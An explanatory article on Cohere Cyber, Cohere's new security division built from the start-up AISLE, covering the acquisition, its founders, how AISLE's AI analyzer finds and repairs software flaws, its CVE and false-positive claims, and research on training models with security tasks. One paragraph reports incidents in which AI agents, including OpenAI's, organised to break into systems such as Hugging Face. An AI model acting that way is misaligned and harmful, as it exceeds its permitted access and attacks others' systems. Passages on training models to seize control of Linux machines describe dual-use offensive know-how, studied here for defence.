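# Cohere Cyber: the security division Cohere formed from AISLE under Ondřej Vlček

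## How Cohere Cyber was formed and who runs it

Cohere Cyber is the cybersecurity division of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses and governments. Cohere formed the division from AISLE, a start-up with offices in Prague and San Francisco whose AI system finds unknown flaws in software and helps repair them. Ondřej Vlček, one of AISLE's three founders and a former chief executive of the Czech antivirus company Avast, runs the division. Cohere proposed buying AISLE in October 2026 and announced on 13 November that the purchase was complete. The division is a few weeks old, and much of what Cohere has published about it describes what it will do.

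Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised the company on another acquisition. Cohere is based in Toronto and had more than 800 employees, not counting AISLE's, according to Scott's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). It sells to organisations, and the products it lists include the Command family of language models, the Embed and Rerank models for searching a company's documents, and North, a platform on which a customer's employees can use AI agents. It targets industries including finance, telecommunications, energy, healthcare and the public sector. The Canadian government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in August 2025, partly to build AI services for government use (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading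 artificial intelligence*, 2025). TD Bank and the telecoms company Bell have also made deals with Cohere.

Cohere calls all this "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a customer or a state can run under its own control, with its own data and infrastructure. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) applies the term to countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan, which want alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Cohere mostly applies it to individual customers, such as a bank that will not send its records to somebody else's servers. Some of these customers also want air-gapped systems, which are cut off from the internet and other outside networks. Cohere also calls its own models "frontier models". The term ordinarily means the most capable models of their time, but here it is the seller's own description.

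AISLE is much smaller and younger, though published accounts disagree on when it was founded. Cohere says 2024, while the news agency ČTK gave 2025 in *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka* (2026), a report in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny. Brejlová's *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*, on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, resolves most of the disagreement by reporting that the founders worked in secret for about a year before they presented the company in 2025. The presentation came that October. CzechTrade's *Czech Millionaire Ondřej Vlček Launches New Global Cybersecurity Venture Aisle* (2025) put the staff at around 40 at the time, spread over several countries. A year later AISLE had about 50.

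Sources differ on AISLE's nationality. ČTK called it an American start-up with a development centre in Prague. *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (McLauchlan, 2026) placed its headquarters in Prague. The Canadian Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026), said the company was split between San Francisco and Prague, which is probably the safest description.

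### The vocabulary of the trade

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Most bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities, but a mistake in how a program handles memory may let an attacker run commands on the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers until someone reports it or uses it. The name refers to the zero days the makers have had to fix it.

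Much of the software in which AISLE looks for flaws is open source, meaning anyone can read the code. Its maintainers, often just a handful of people, decide which reports and fixes to accept. They have to check whether each reported flaw is real, and a false positive, a report of a flaw that doesn't exist, takes up an hour or an afternoon of their time. A real flaw that matters for security normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier for one confirmed vulnerability.

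AISLE's headline figure is more than 500 CVEs in over 100 software projects in its first public year. Companies like to count CVEs because they are public and someone other than the finder has usually had a say in them. But a trivial flaw and a disastrous one each count as one CVE, and the total doesn't show how many false reports maintainers had to read. Brejlová noted that AISLE recently became authorised to assign CVE identifiers itself. That could raise doubts about outside checking, but Cohere says the relevant maintainers review the findings independently.

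### From letter of intent to closing

Vlček wrote on LinkedIn, according to Brejlová, that he first dealt with Cohere while working with a customer, and that the two teams gradually found that their technologies complemented each other. On Thursday 15 October 2026, Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. A letter of intent sets out a deal that both sides mean to make, usually before they sign the binding contract, and Cohere accordingly wrote of a "proposed agreement" and of what AISLE "would" add.

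McLauchlan tied the purchase to a run of incidents that had alarmed governments and large firms. OpenAI had revealed that its agents organised to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Google then disclosed hacking incidents of their own, and the Canadian government reported an attempted attack by an AI agent on Library and Archives Canada. AISLE had drawn attention that week with its findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The incidents help explain why Cohere could present security as the next thing its customers would ask for, though they may not have caused the deal, since the two companies were evidently talking already.

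Brejlová reported in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle* that Vlček had announced the completed purchase on LinkedIn. "We are closing one chapter and opening another," he wrote in Czech. Cohere published its own announcement on Friday 13 November, less than a month after the letter of intent, and said it had also bought a second company, cubic.

### What AISLE cost

The price is not publicly known. In October Cohere did not disclose the deal's value, structure or expected closing date, the Canadian Press reported. Scott found no financial terms when the deal closed, either. The structure matters almost as much as the price because Cohere was buying a team of about 50 people. The split between cash and Cohere shares, and any payments that depend on the founders staying, would give some idea of how long they have reason to stay.

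The day after the letter of intent, Selix (2026), in *Vlčkův startup má přejít ke Cohere. Ve hře jsou miliardy*, nonetheless wrote in the Czech tabloid Blesk that the deal's value could run to billions but was not yet known. A month later, Mareš (2026), in *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje*, introduced an interview with Vlček in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny by calling the sale "miliardová", meaning worth a billion or billions. The word is easy to misread in translation, and he did not specify a currency.

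The difference is large. At the rate used in ČTK's October report, which converted $20 billion into 434.3 billion crowns, one billion crowns is roughly $46 million. Crowns seem the better guess, because a Czech business paper writing for Czech readers can leave the home currency unstated but would have good reason to specify dollars. Mareš also wrote that Vlček had been certain AISLE would become a "unicorn", a private start-up worth at least a billion dollars, but that things had turned out differently. That would be an odd remark about a company that had just sold for a billion dollars, though he may only have meant that AISLE did not stay independent long enough to earn the label.

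If "miliardová" refers to crowns, it would fit anything from about $46 million to several hundred million dollars. This range is inferred from one adjective and doesn't establish the price. Hospodářské noviny noted that AISLE's employees would benefit from the sale as well as its founders.

### Three founders, three jobs

In October Cohere listed the appointments under a heading that described all three founders as taking leadership roles "within newly-formed Cohere Cyber". Judging by the job descriptions, only one of the three roles is plainly inside the division.

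Vlček, formerly AISLE's chief executive, becomes senior vice president of Cohere Cyber. He will lead what Cohere describes as a "newly-established global cybersecurity business", so he is presumably responsible for customers and revenue as well as technology.

Jaya Baloo, AISLE's chief operating officer, becomes Cohere's chief information security officer, responsible for protecting the company's own systems and data. Her work covers all of Cohere, not just the security division. It still affects the division's prospects, because Cohere asks governments to trust it with their defences, and a break-in at the company could weaken that trust.

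Baloo may also hold a second post. Brejlová's Lupa.cz report on the completed purchase calls Baloo both CISO and "technologická ředitelka (CIO)". The Czech means "technology director", but CIO normally stands for chief information officer, the executive who runs a company's internal IT. Holding both jobs would not be unusual in a company of this size, and Lupa may have got the detail from Vlček's notice. But Cohere's text of 13 November lists only the security post, and it is better evidence for a Cohere job title.

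Stanislav Fort, who was AISLE's chief technology officer and chief scientist and led its research, becomes vice president, AI security, at Cohere. Before AISLE, he worked at Anthropic and Google's DeepMind. According to Cohere, he joins the company's "core model research and training efforts" while leading its research on AI security. In a statement Brejlová quoted in October, AISLE said he would work with Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder and chief technology officer, to connect security research with the development and training of Cohere's models.

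The person who led the science behind AISLE's system now works where Cohere trains its models, while the person who led the company runs the business that sells the results. This arrangement follows from Cohere's reason for the purchase, which is that the two kinds of work improve each other. It also carries a risk, because the division will depend on research under an executive whose main duties lie elsewhere. Cohere's October list of appointments did not include a technical head for Cohere Cyber.

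It is also unclear how many people work in the division. An AISLE spokesperson told BetaKit that all of the roughly 50 full-time employees would join Cohere, and Cohere told Reuters the same, according to ČTK. e15's *Bývalý šéf Avastu Ondřej Vlček prodává svůj AI start-up* put all 50 in the new division. That number is too high if Baloo and Fort have company-wide jobs, and some of Fort's researchers might follow him. Brejlová wrote in October that "most" of the team would move. Vlček did not say in his notice of completion how many people the division would employ. A few dozen at the start is a reasonable guess.

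### Vlček before AISLE, and why he sold

Vlček spent years in the top management of Avast, a company known for its home antivirus software, and became its chief executive. CzechTrade, the Czech state's export agency, credits him as one of the main people behind Avast's expansion abroad. He was later president of Gen Digital, the American group formed when Avast merged with NortonLifeLock, the maker of Norton antivirus. He therefore already had experience of taking a Czech security company into a larger North American one.

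When AISLE came out of secrecy in October 2025, Vlček told Hospodářské noviny that he had no doubt it would become a unicorn. In November 2026, he explained to the same paper why he had sold it. The headline summarized his position roughly as "We didn't want to sell right away, but this chance won't come again." Asked what had changed, Vlček said he did not entirely regard the sale as an exit, because he was not leaving. He said he and his colleagues could now do everything on a larger scale inside a larger company.

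He had made much the same case in October, with more emphasis on AISLE's mission. He wrote on LinkedIn that the original mission was to protect democratic societies from cyberattacks that use AI, and that joining Cohere would let the team pursue it far more widely.

These are a seller's reasons, given in public after the decision, and founders who sell early nearly always talk about scale. Still, the reasons are consistent from month to month and fit the facts. AISLE had 50 people and no frontier model of its own. Cohere had its own models and a sales force that already called on banks and ministries, and it had secured most of a new financing round. The reasons do not show that AISLE had to sell to grow. Vlček said the founders had not wanted to sell right away, which suggests that they thought they had other options.

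### The other companies Cohere bought

AISLE was one of four companies that Cohere bought or agreed to join with in 2026. The first and largest deal was with Aleph Alpha, an AI company from Heidelberg that works mainly for governments and regulated industries. On 24 April the two companies announced a plan to combine, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Companies in the Schwarz Group, the German retail group that includes Schwarz Digits, committed €500 million in financing alongside the plan. In May Cohere announced that it had bought Reliant AI, which has offices in Montreal and Berlin and builds AI for drug makers and healthcare. AISLE and cubic followed in the autumn.

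Cohere divided the roles of Reliant's founders in a similar way when it bought that company. Baker McKenzie reported that Karl Moritz Hermann would become vice president of "AI Verticalizations", a job adapting AI to particular industries, and that Marc Bellemare would become vice president of modelling. The roles of AISLE's Vlček and Fort are likewise split between the industry and the models. Cohere seems to buy specialist companies partly for their knowledge of a field and partly for researchers who can improve its models.

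Cohere wrote on 13 November that with AISLE and cubic it had "completed four strategic M&A transactions this year", counting Aleph Alpha among them. On the same day Scott, writing for the Canadian technology site BetaKit, described the Aleph Alpha merger as being in the final stages of completion. A month earlier BetaKit had listed it as still subject to regulatory approval. Cohere's own wording has also varied. The October announcement on its website refers to "our acquisition of Reliant AI and partnership with Aleph Alpha", while the version carried by the press-release service WebWire refers to the "acquisitions" of both. A cautious reading is that by 13 November Cohere had closed three deals and was close to closing the fourth. This affects Cohere Cyber only indirectly, through the combined company's European reach, which the division is supposed to use.

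Cubic is easier to confuse with Cohere Cyber, because it also deals with flaws in code. The London start-up makes code review software, which checks the changes programmers propose before they become part of a product. Scott says Cohere expects cubic's team and tools to help its engineers spot vulnerabilities, improve their code and work faster. The team will set up what Cohere calls a "secure coding vertical" inside the company. AISLE, by contrast, made its name by searching code already in use, some of it decades old, for flaws that others had missed.

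Scott described cubic's vertical and AISLE's division separately, and there is no sign that cubic's team reports to Vlček. That separation may not last, because a customer who pays to have old vulnerabilities found will probably also want to stop its programmers from adding new ones. Cohere will eventually have to decide whether these are one product or two.

### What Cohere promises customers

In October Cohere set out five things that it expects the combined company to do better:

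- detect threats and provide security across the systems it installs for businesses and public bodies;
- govern and monitor AI agents and automated workflows, so that a customer can see what they are doing;
- protect sensitive data and the systems an organisation cannot do without;
- support secure AI in private clouds, on customers' own premises and in fully air-gapped networks;
- develop AI systems that can identify, rank and respond to new threats.

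The list is surprising because it omits finding and repairing unknown software vulnerabilities, which is what AISLE does and what Cohere paid for. Cohere mentions this work further down, where it writes that it wants to make finding, checking and fixing vulnerabilities "a continuous, scalable capability". Several of the five promises are about making Cohere's existing platform safer to use. Monitoring AI agents, for example, is a different job from checking a code library for memory errors, and a team that excels at one has no automatic advantage at the other. The air-gapped promise is closer to AISLE's work. A ministry or a power company might want a tool that searches its private code without any of that code leaving the building. Zhang made a similar argument for the purchase, saying that defenders too often have to expose their intellectual property to a provider to secure their systems.

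Cohere gave no product names, prices or launch dates for any of this in October. The menu with its 13 November announcement listed North, Compass, Model Vault and the individual models, but no product under the Cohere Cyber name. On 19 November, Hospodářské noviny published its interview with Vlček, with a page title about turning Prague into a top centre for AI.

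## How AISLE's system finds, checks and repairs flaws

Cohere Cyber inherits software that AISLE calls the analyzer, which directs one or more AI models to search code, check what they find and write repairs. The models read code and reason about it roughly as a security researcher would, while ordinary software passes work between them and runs tests. Most of what outsiders know about how the analyzer works comes from AISLE's product pages, articles by its staff, and an interview that Jaya Baloo gave to the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in September. The results are easier to check because the projects that AISLE searched keep their own records.

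### From a suspicion to a report

People first choose which software to search. Baloo said AISLE began with open-source projects such as OpenSSL, which other programs use for encryption, because a maintainer is an unbiased judge of whether a finding is real. Within a project, the analyzer narrows the search itself. AISLE's *Why AI-Native Cybersecurity Is the Best Approach to Vulnerability Management* describes thousands of agents working in parallel, some of which pick out the functions worth examining. An agent is an AI model with a particular task and the tools to do it, and a function is a named block of code that does one job. Ordinary software can help by splitting the code into pieces. Baloo described this method for a small scanner AISLE published, whose model could not take in a whole codebase at once.

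An agent then reads the code and identifies suspected flaws. Older scanners mostly match code against lists of known bad patterns. A language model can compare what a function seems meant to do with what it does, and so detect, for example, that it uses a number from an untrusted source without checking it. AISLE uses different models for different tasks and runs internal tests to find which does best at each. Baloo called these tests a prime part of the company's intellectual property. According to The Next Web, AISLE's offline product Snapshot also uses AI-guided fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes.

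A model that reads a thousand functions can flag plausible flaws in many of them, so the analyzer needs a way to discard most of these findings. Other agents re-examine each finding from different starting points, and Baloo said the system combines them with deterministic software, which gives the same answer every time. A finding's importance depends largely on whether an attacker could reach the flaw, since code can contain a real mistake that no outside input ever reaches.

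Trizna's *How AISLE Unifies Detection and Remediation at Scale* describes one such check. The vulnerability was already public, so the case illustrates checking and repair but not discovery. Another company's scanner had marked a customer's application as critical because it relied on an old version of tar, a library for unpacking archives. The flaw in tar had a published severity score of 8.1 out of 10. The application used tar only indirectly, through a database package that used a build tool, which in turn used tar. An agent traced this chain and found that the build tool called tar in only one place, to unpack files from the official site of Node.js, the platform the application ran on. Unless somebody changed the tool's settings, an attacker would have to tamper with that connection or break into the site to exploit the flaw.

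The system then put the evidence into a fixed format, and a scoring agent turned it into a number. The agent gave the finding 1.5, a low priority, because the affected component was an internal tool handling trusted data. It did so even though a public forecasting system had given the flaw a score of 85% for likely use by attackers, and other agents had found working attack code with documentation in Japanese. Trizna writes that the scoring agent "never guesses; it synthesizes", which is a strong claim for a language model. The fixed format lets a person trace each reason to its source, but the model still sets how much weight each reason gets.

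Another agent wrote the repair. It consulted stored notes on past upgrades, looked at how the customer's code used the database package, and concluded that moving to a newer version would be enough. Ordinary software then ran the project's existing tests. If any had failed, the agent would have revised its work and tried again. All of them passed, though Trizna concedes that the customer had only a "humble test suite", so this was weaker evidence than a more thorough suite would have given. AISLE's *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, the company's home page in November, adds that agents can write further tests and run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. According to the same page, developers accept 85% of the fixes.

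For an open-source project, AISLE's last step is to report the flaw to the maintainers. Baloo said each report includes the flaw, its location in the code, a suggested fix and, where possible, code demonstrating that the flaw is real. AISLE sends fewer reports than it could. On the earliest runs, its staff also checked the results by hand because they did not yet trust them. The maintainers, whose time is limited, then confirm the flaw, decide whether it deserves a CVE or is only a bug, choose a fix and release it. AISLE's *CNA Disclosure Policy* sets a 60-day disclosure timeline for critical flaws, or a shorter one if attackers are already using them.

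### How far "autonomous" is accurate

AISLE calls the analyzer autonomous on nearly every page about it. Vlček used the word in *Accelerating to Zero*, his October 2025 introduction to the company, where he also wrote that "human operators need to stay fully in control". Both can be true if the analyzer searches unattended and a person approves its results, which seems to be how the OpenSSL work went. AISLE says that people chose the target, oversaw and improved the system, and reviewed fixes and reports before sending them, although the review rarely changed anything. It also called the OpenSSL maintainers' deep knowledge of their code "essential" for validating findings and developing sound fixes.

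AISLE says its staff don't find the flaws themselves, which is hard to verify independently. OpenSSL credits each flaw to named people at AISLE, so its records show that the flaw was real and who reported it, but not how long anyone spent finding it. AISLE's claim is believable, mainly because a company of 50 people would struggle to find flaws by hand at the rate AISLE reported them this autumn.

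The search can fairly be called autonomous, but much of the work between finding a flaw and releasing repaired software still falls to people. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort writes that someone must review the report, verify the flaw, write or check the patch, coordinate the announcement and ship the release. He warned that if discovery speeds up but the number of people who can do this work stays flat, the result may be burnout instead of better security.

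Maintainers have also started using the analyzer on new code, where a person starts it. Fort describes how Tomáš Mráz, OpenSSL's chief technical officer, ran it on a proposed addition to the library's encryption code. It flagged six possible problems, including one that could have let the program write outside its allotted memory. Another member of the OpenSSL team replied, "I'm impressed by this catch!"

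### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The most serious flaw AISLE has found in OpenSSL is CVE-2025-15467, which was in the code for opening encrypted messages in CMS, a format commonly used for secure email.

Some CMS messages carry an initialization vector, a non-secret value that makes the same text encrypt differently each time. OpenSSL had set aside 16 bytes of memory for this value. AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* explains that the code copied the whole value from the incoming message without checking that it would fit. A longer value overwrote neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

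The sender of the message controlled the length. OpenSSL also did the copying before checking whether the message was authentic, so an attacker would not have needed a valid key. The overflow could crash the receiving program. It might also have let the attacker run commands on the machine, but that would have been much harder. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* notes that protections built into the company's version of OpenSSL reduce the risk of an attacker running commands but do not rule out crashes. AISLE wrote that an attacker would probably need further flaws to do more than cause a crash.

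Fort reported the flaw on 14 December 2025. *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mráz, 2026) credits the repair to Igor Ustinov and lists an AISLE affiliation for Fort but not for him. The repaired code, which SentinelOne quotes, limits the copy to the size of the reserved memory and rejects any message with a longer value. OpenSSL released the repair for all five affected version lines on 27 January 2026, 44 days after the report.

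On 10 February Jan Lübbe, of the German company Pengutronix, reported that the flaw also affected a second, closely related type of message. Mráz corrected the advisory on 25 February. The versions that users needed to install stayed the same, so the existing repair evidently covered both types. AISLE's software found the flaw, but a person outside the company is credited with repairing it, and another outsider noticed that the public description was too narrow.

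OpenSSL rated the flaw's severity High, the second-highest of its four grades. In February, Fort cited a score of 9.8 out of 10 from NIST, the American standards agency. OSV's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, now gives 8.8, a score that assumes an attack needs some action by a user.

### Twenty flaws in OpenSSL

AISLE started searching OpenSSL in August 2025. By 29 October, it had found three of the four OpenSSL flaws that had received CVEs that year (Fort, 2025, *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*). OpenSSL's January release fixed twelve more flaws, and AISLE had reported all of them. Ten of the twelve had 2025 CVE numbers, which brought AISLE's total for the year to 13 of 14. In April, it found five of seven flaws.

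| OpenSSL release | CVEs announced | Found by AISLE | OpenSSL's ratings of AISLE's finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low |
| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 5 Low |

Sixteen of the 20 flaws are therefore rated Low severity. AISLE argues, with some justification, that a Low rating means more in OpenSSL than elsewhere, because the project fixes many reported problems without giving them a CVE. Some of the January flaws had also been in the code since 1998, despite decades of review and automated testing by others.

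OpenSSL's own records support these numbers, but they also show that AISLE did not always work alone. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the Moderate flaw from January to two AISLE researchers and to Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, and credits its repair to Mráz. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, acknowledges that other teams independently reported three of AISLE's five finds from April, including researchers from Tencent and the security firm Praetorian. Anthropic reported one of the three 63 days after AISLE did. AISLE's high share in January may partly reflect how few others were searching OpenSSL this way in late 2025.

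OpenSSL's official releases included AISLE's fixes for 10 of the 20 flaws, five of them in January; others supplied the final code for the rest. Fort explains that when an advisory credits a fix to an AISLE researcher, the AI system wrote the patch and the maintainers accepted it as it was or with minor changes. Half is an impressive proportion, since a patch for OpenSSL has to suit several versions and satisfy very particular reviewers. AISLE also reported six problems, none with a CVE, that the maintainers fixed before the faulty code reached any release.

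### More than 500 CVEs

AISLE announced on 14 October 2026 that its public tally had passed 500, in *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026). The tally had been 231 in June, 261 in early July and 381 in early September, and AISLE's home page listed more than 650 in November.

AISLE's September tally, the best guide to severity, covers 381 flaws in 105 projects. AISLE classed 186 of the flaws, about 49%, as high or critical, compared with about 41% in June. These classes generally follow CVSS, a standard formula that scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its features. CVSS scores can differ sharply from the ratings given by people who know the software. In one extreme case, OpenSSL rated one of its April flaws Low because an attack would need unusual conditions, but the flaw scored 9.1, which is critical, in the American National Vulnerability Database.

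No single project seems to have dominated the first 500 flaws. OpenEMR, a medical records system, accounted for 38, and WeKan, a planning tool, for 24. OpenSSL accounted for 20 and curl for 30 between July and October. Together, the four make up less than a quarter of the total.

AISLE's list for early November has 142 CVEs, and 125 of them are in FFmpeg, a widely used set of tools for handling video and audio. These 125 account for most of the rise from 500 to 650. Of them, 34 are listed as high severity, 87 as medium and four as low, so severe flaws make up a much smaller share of this batch than of the September total.

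A CVE from a project like OpenSSL is good outside evidence that a flaw is real. Its maintainers are busy and cautious, and Fort points out that they have good reason to reject a doubtful report. But Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, warns that an unverified report from an AI tool can lead to a CVE for a flaw that doesn't exist. AISLE can now issue CVE identifiers itself, but has said that its earlier disclosures went through the authority responsible for each project. The November list doesn't show who issued the 125 FFmpeg identifiers.

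Counts also depend heavily on where the finder looks. The host of Open Source Security recalled a joke from Steve Christey, one of the founders of the CVE system, about "PHP golf", in which people who wanted credit for CVEs picked any obscure project written in the PHP language and collected its flaws. AISLE built its reputation on much harder targets, but its total includes easier ones. One entry, for the chat program Zulip, has a severity score of 1.1, while others, in the FreeBSD operating system, score 9.8.

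Nine of the FFmpeg entries have consecutive numbers and describe nearly the same flaw: an oversized piece of input makes the program use a memory address that doesn't exist, which would normally crash it. The mistake occurs in nine components, so nine CVEs are legitimate, but a researcher who spotted the pattern once could find the rest far more easily than unrelated flaws.

CVE counts can also understate AISLE's work. Fort wrote in February that AISLE had found several hundred more flaws in projects that don't assign CVEs, and flaws the analyzer catches in new code never receive one. Baloo said a CVE is necessary when people need to know about a problem but has no inherent merit, and Fort wrote that what matters is how many findings made the software more secure. That would be a better measure but harder to produce, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

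### The false-positive rate

Vlček and the AISLE researcher Adam Krivka claimed a false-positive rate below 5% in a talk at [un]prompted 2026, a conference for people who work on AI and security. A summary of the talk (Krivka and Vlček, 2026), published in *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, gives the rate alongside more than 500 verified flaws and 133 CVEs from six months of work, but does not define the rate. The Next Web later repeated "under 5%" as a company claim, also without defining it.

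In statistics, a false-positive rate is the share of sound items that a test wrongly flags. Security companies usually use the term for the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real, and AISLE probably does too. Which findings are counted matters more than the definition. The rate would be far higher for everything the agents suspect than for the reports that pass checking, and it also depends on who decides that a report was false.

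AISLE's other figures for false positives don't match. Baloo told Open Source Security that the rate for reports to maintainers was zero or perhaps 1%. An AISLE product page lists a rate of less than 10%, against an industry average of about 90%. On its November home page, AISLE claimed that 91% of findings on real-world code were true, which implies that about 9% were false. These figures could all be correct if they describe different stages or different code. The rate would plausibly be lowest where AISLE withholds doubtful findings from its reports.

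AISLE also advertises that it removes 95% of the false positives on customers' code, a figure that is easy to mistake for the 5% claim. If an ordinary scanner produces 1,000 reports and 900 are false, in line with the industry average AISLE gives, removing 95% of the false ones leaves 45 alongside 100 real flaws. About 31% of the remaining reports would still be false.

The closest thing to an outside test covers only one batch of findings from one project. In August AISLE sent 29 findings to curl, and it says the maintainers ruled one of them a false positive. That rate, about 3%, is consistent with the claim made at the conference. The choice of model can also greatly affect the rate. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's small published scanner with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and got so many false positives that the real flaw was hard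 to pick out. AISLE's full analyzer does far more checking than that scanner, but the company sells it for use with "the AI model of your choice", and customers who choose their own model would have to measure the rate again.

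## Cohere's case for joining model development and security work

AISLE built the analyzer to run on other companies' models, but Cohere develops its own. Cohere's technical argument for the purchase, as it wrote in October, is that a model and the specialised system around it "can reinforce each other". A better model makes the analyzer better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and Cohere wrote that "difficult, verifiable security problems can help evaluate and improve future models".

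A company can improve the analyzer with a better model by renting or downloading one, but to improve the model with security problems it needs a role in training, which Cohere has and AISLE lacked. The case for buying AISLE rather than signing a supply contract with it therefore depends mostly on the claim that security problems can improve the model. That claim also best explains Fort's position in Cohere's model research. Cohere made it cautiously, describing it as something it sees an opportunity to explore.

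### Better models make better analyzers

There is good evidence that the model matters. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several open-weight models repaired the same 200 known vulnerabilities, using the same basic setup of a command line and written instructions. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B repaired 4.8% of them, its larger Gemma-4-31B 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 59.5%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 87.5%.

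A strong model can also improve the software around a weaker one. In the same study, a model read the records of Gemma-4-31B's failed repairs and rewrote Gemma's instructions and tools. The repair rate rose by 32.2 percentage points when Claude Opus 5.5 did this, 26.7 points when Muse-Glimmer did, and only 6.5 points when Gemma rewrote its own. This is a fairly literal case of model and system reinforcing each other, and it suggests that a better model could help AISLE's engineers build the analyzer as well as run it.

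But the researchers owned none of these models. They downloaded the open-weight ones and spent about $22 on Claude for the Gemma-4-31B work. Owning models could even make the analyzer worse. AISLE has so far picked whichever model does best at each task, but Cohere could move the analyzer to its own models for commercial reasons, even if they were worse at reading code. Cohere did not say in October which models the analyzer will use.

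### How a security problem trains a model

The training claim depends on reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to how its attempts turn out. It suits verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result. Repairing a memory flaw is a good example. The trainers supply a vulnerable program and an input that crashes it, and the model has to change the code so that the program still builds and no longer crashes. One round of training goes like this:

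1. The model attempts the same repair several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checking program builds each repaired version, feeds it the crashing input, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software averages the rewards and subtracts that average from each attempt's own reward. Researchers call the difference the attempt's advantage.
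4. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a buffer overflow, and two of them pass. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failed attempt has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training pushes the model strongly towards each success and weakly away from each failure, and the totals balance (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25). Some versions of the method also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.43 here, which changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58 but keeps their signs the same.

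If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. The model also learns nothing if all eight pass, because every advantage is again 0. Difficult problems are therefore useful only if the model can sometimes solve them, and a problem that is useful for training a strong model may be useless for a weak one.

This method suits repairing flaws better than finding them, because although a crash proves that a flaw exists, no simple test can prove that a large program has none. Researchers work around this either by asking the model to trigger a known flaw or by having another model judge the first model's explanation.

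### What researchers have achieved this way

Two studies got large gains from training small models of about 4 billion parameters. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) used pairs of code samples, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to identify the flaw in the first sample and recognise that it was gone from the second. It first imitated worked answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then went through reinforcement learning. It ended up scoring 21.1%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 21.6%. The reinforcement learning took about 384 GPU-hours, which is very little by the standards of commercial training.

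*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) used the same two stages for a different task, gaining full control of a Linux machine within 20 steps. Ten of its 12 test scenarios came from vulnerability families covered in the model's training, so the result mainly concerns new examples of familiar problems.

Lbath and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the two Gemma models, without an imitation stage, as a comparison for their rewritten tools.

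| Study | Model | Task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Detect a flaw, and its absence after repair | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.1% |
| *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* | 4 billion parameters | Take control of a Linux machine | 40.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Repair a flaw | 45.5% | not used | 57.5% |
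| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Repair a flaw | 4.8% | not used | 4.5% |

The smaller Gemma model did not improve significantly even after 3,584 attempts. It almost never succeeded, so nearly every group of attempts looked like the all-fail case above. Training raised the larger model to 57.5% after 384 attempts and 77.7% after 1,408. Rewriting its tools and instructions instead got it to the same 77.7% with only 190 attempts. The comparison doesn't show whether the gains from the two methods add up when combined, which is the question that matters most to Cohere.

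The closest precedent for Cohere's plan comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a general model with 1.02 trillion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, including coding (68% of the mix) and security (4%). The security tasks required the model to write an input that triggers a particular known flaw. The model scored 94.0 on CyberGym, a public test of the same skill, up from its predecessor's 40.0.

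That is a huge jump, but it doesn't isolate the effect of security tasks. The new model also had far more coding practice than the old one, among other changes, and Xiaomi corrected faulty test environments in CyberGym before using it. Measuring the effect of the 4% would take a second run without it, which would cost millions of dollars.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

If security problems only make a model better at security, Cohere gets a good security model, which would help the division but would not improve "future models" in general.

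The best evidence of wider gains comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned more than 1,000 published CVEs into runnable repair tasks, recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on them, and trained Qwen3-32B on the recordings. Qwen3-32B's score on a new set of vulnerabilities rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 mostly general command-line tasks, it rose from 12.5% to 31.3%.

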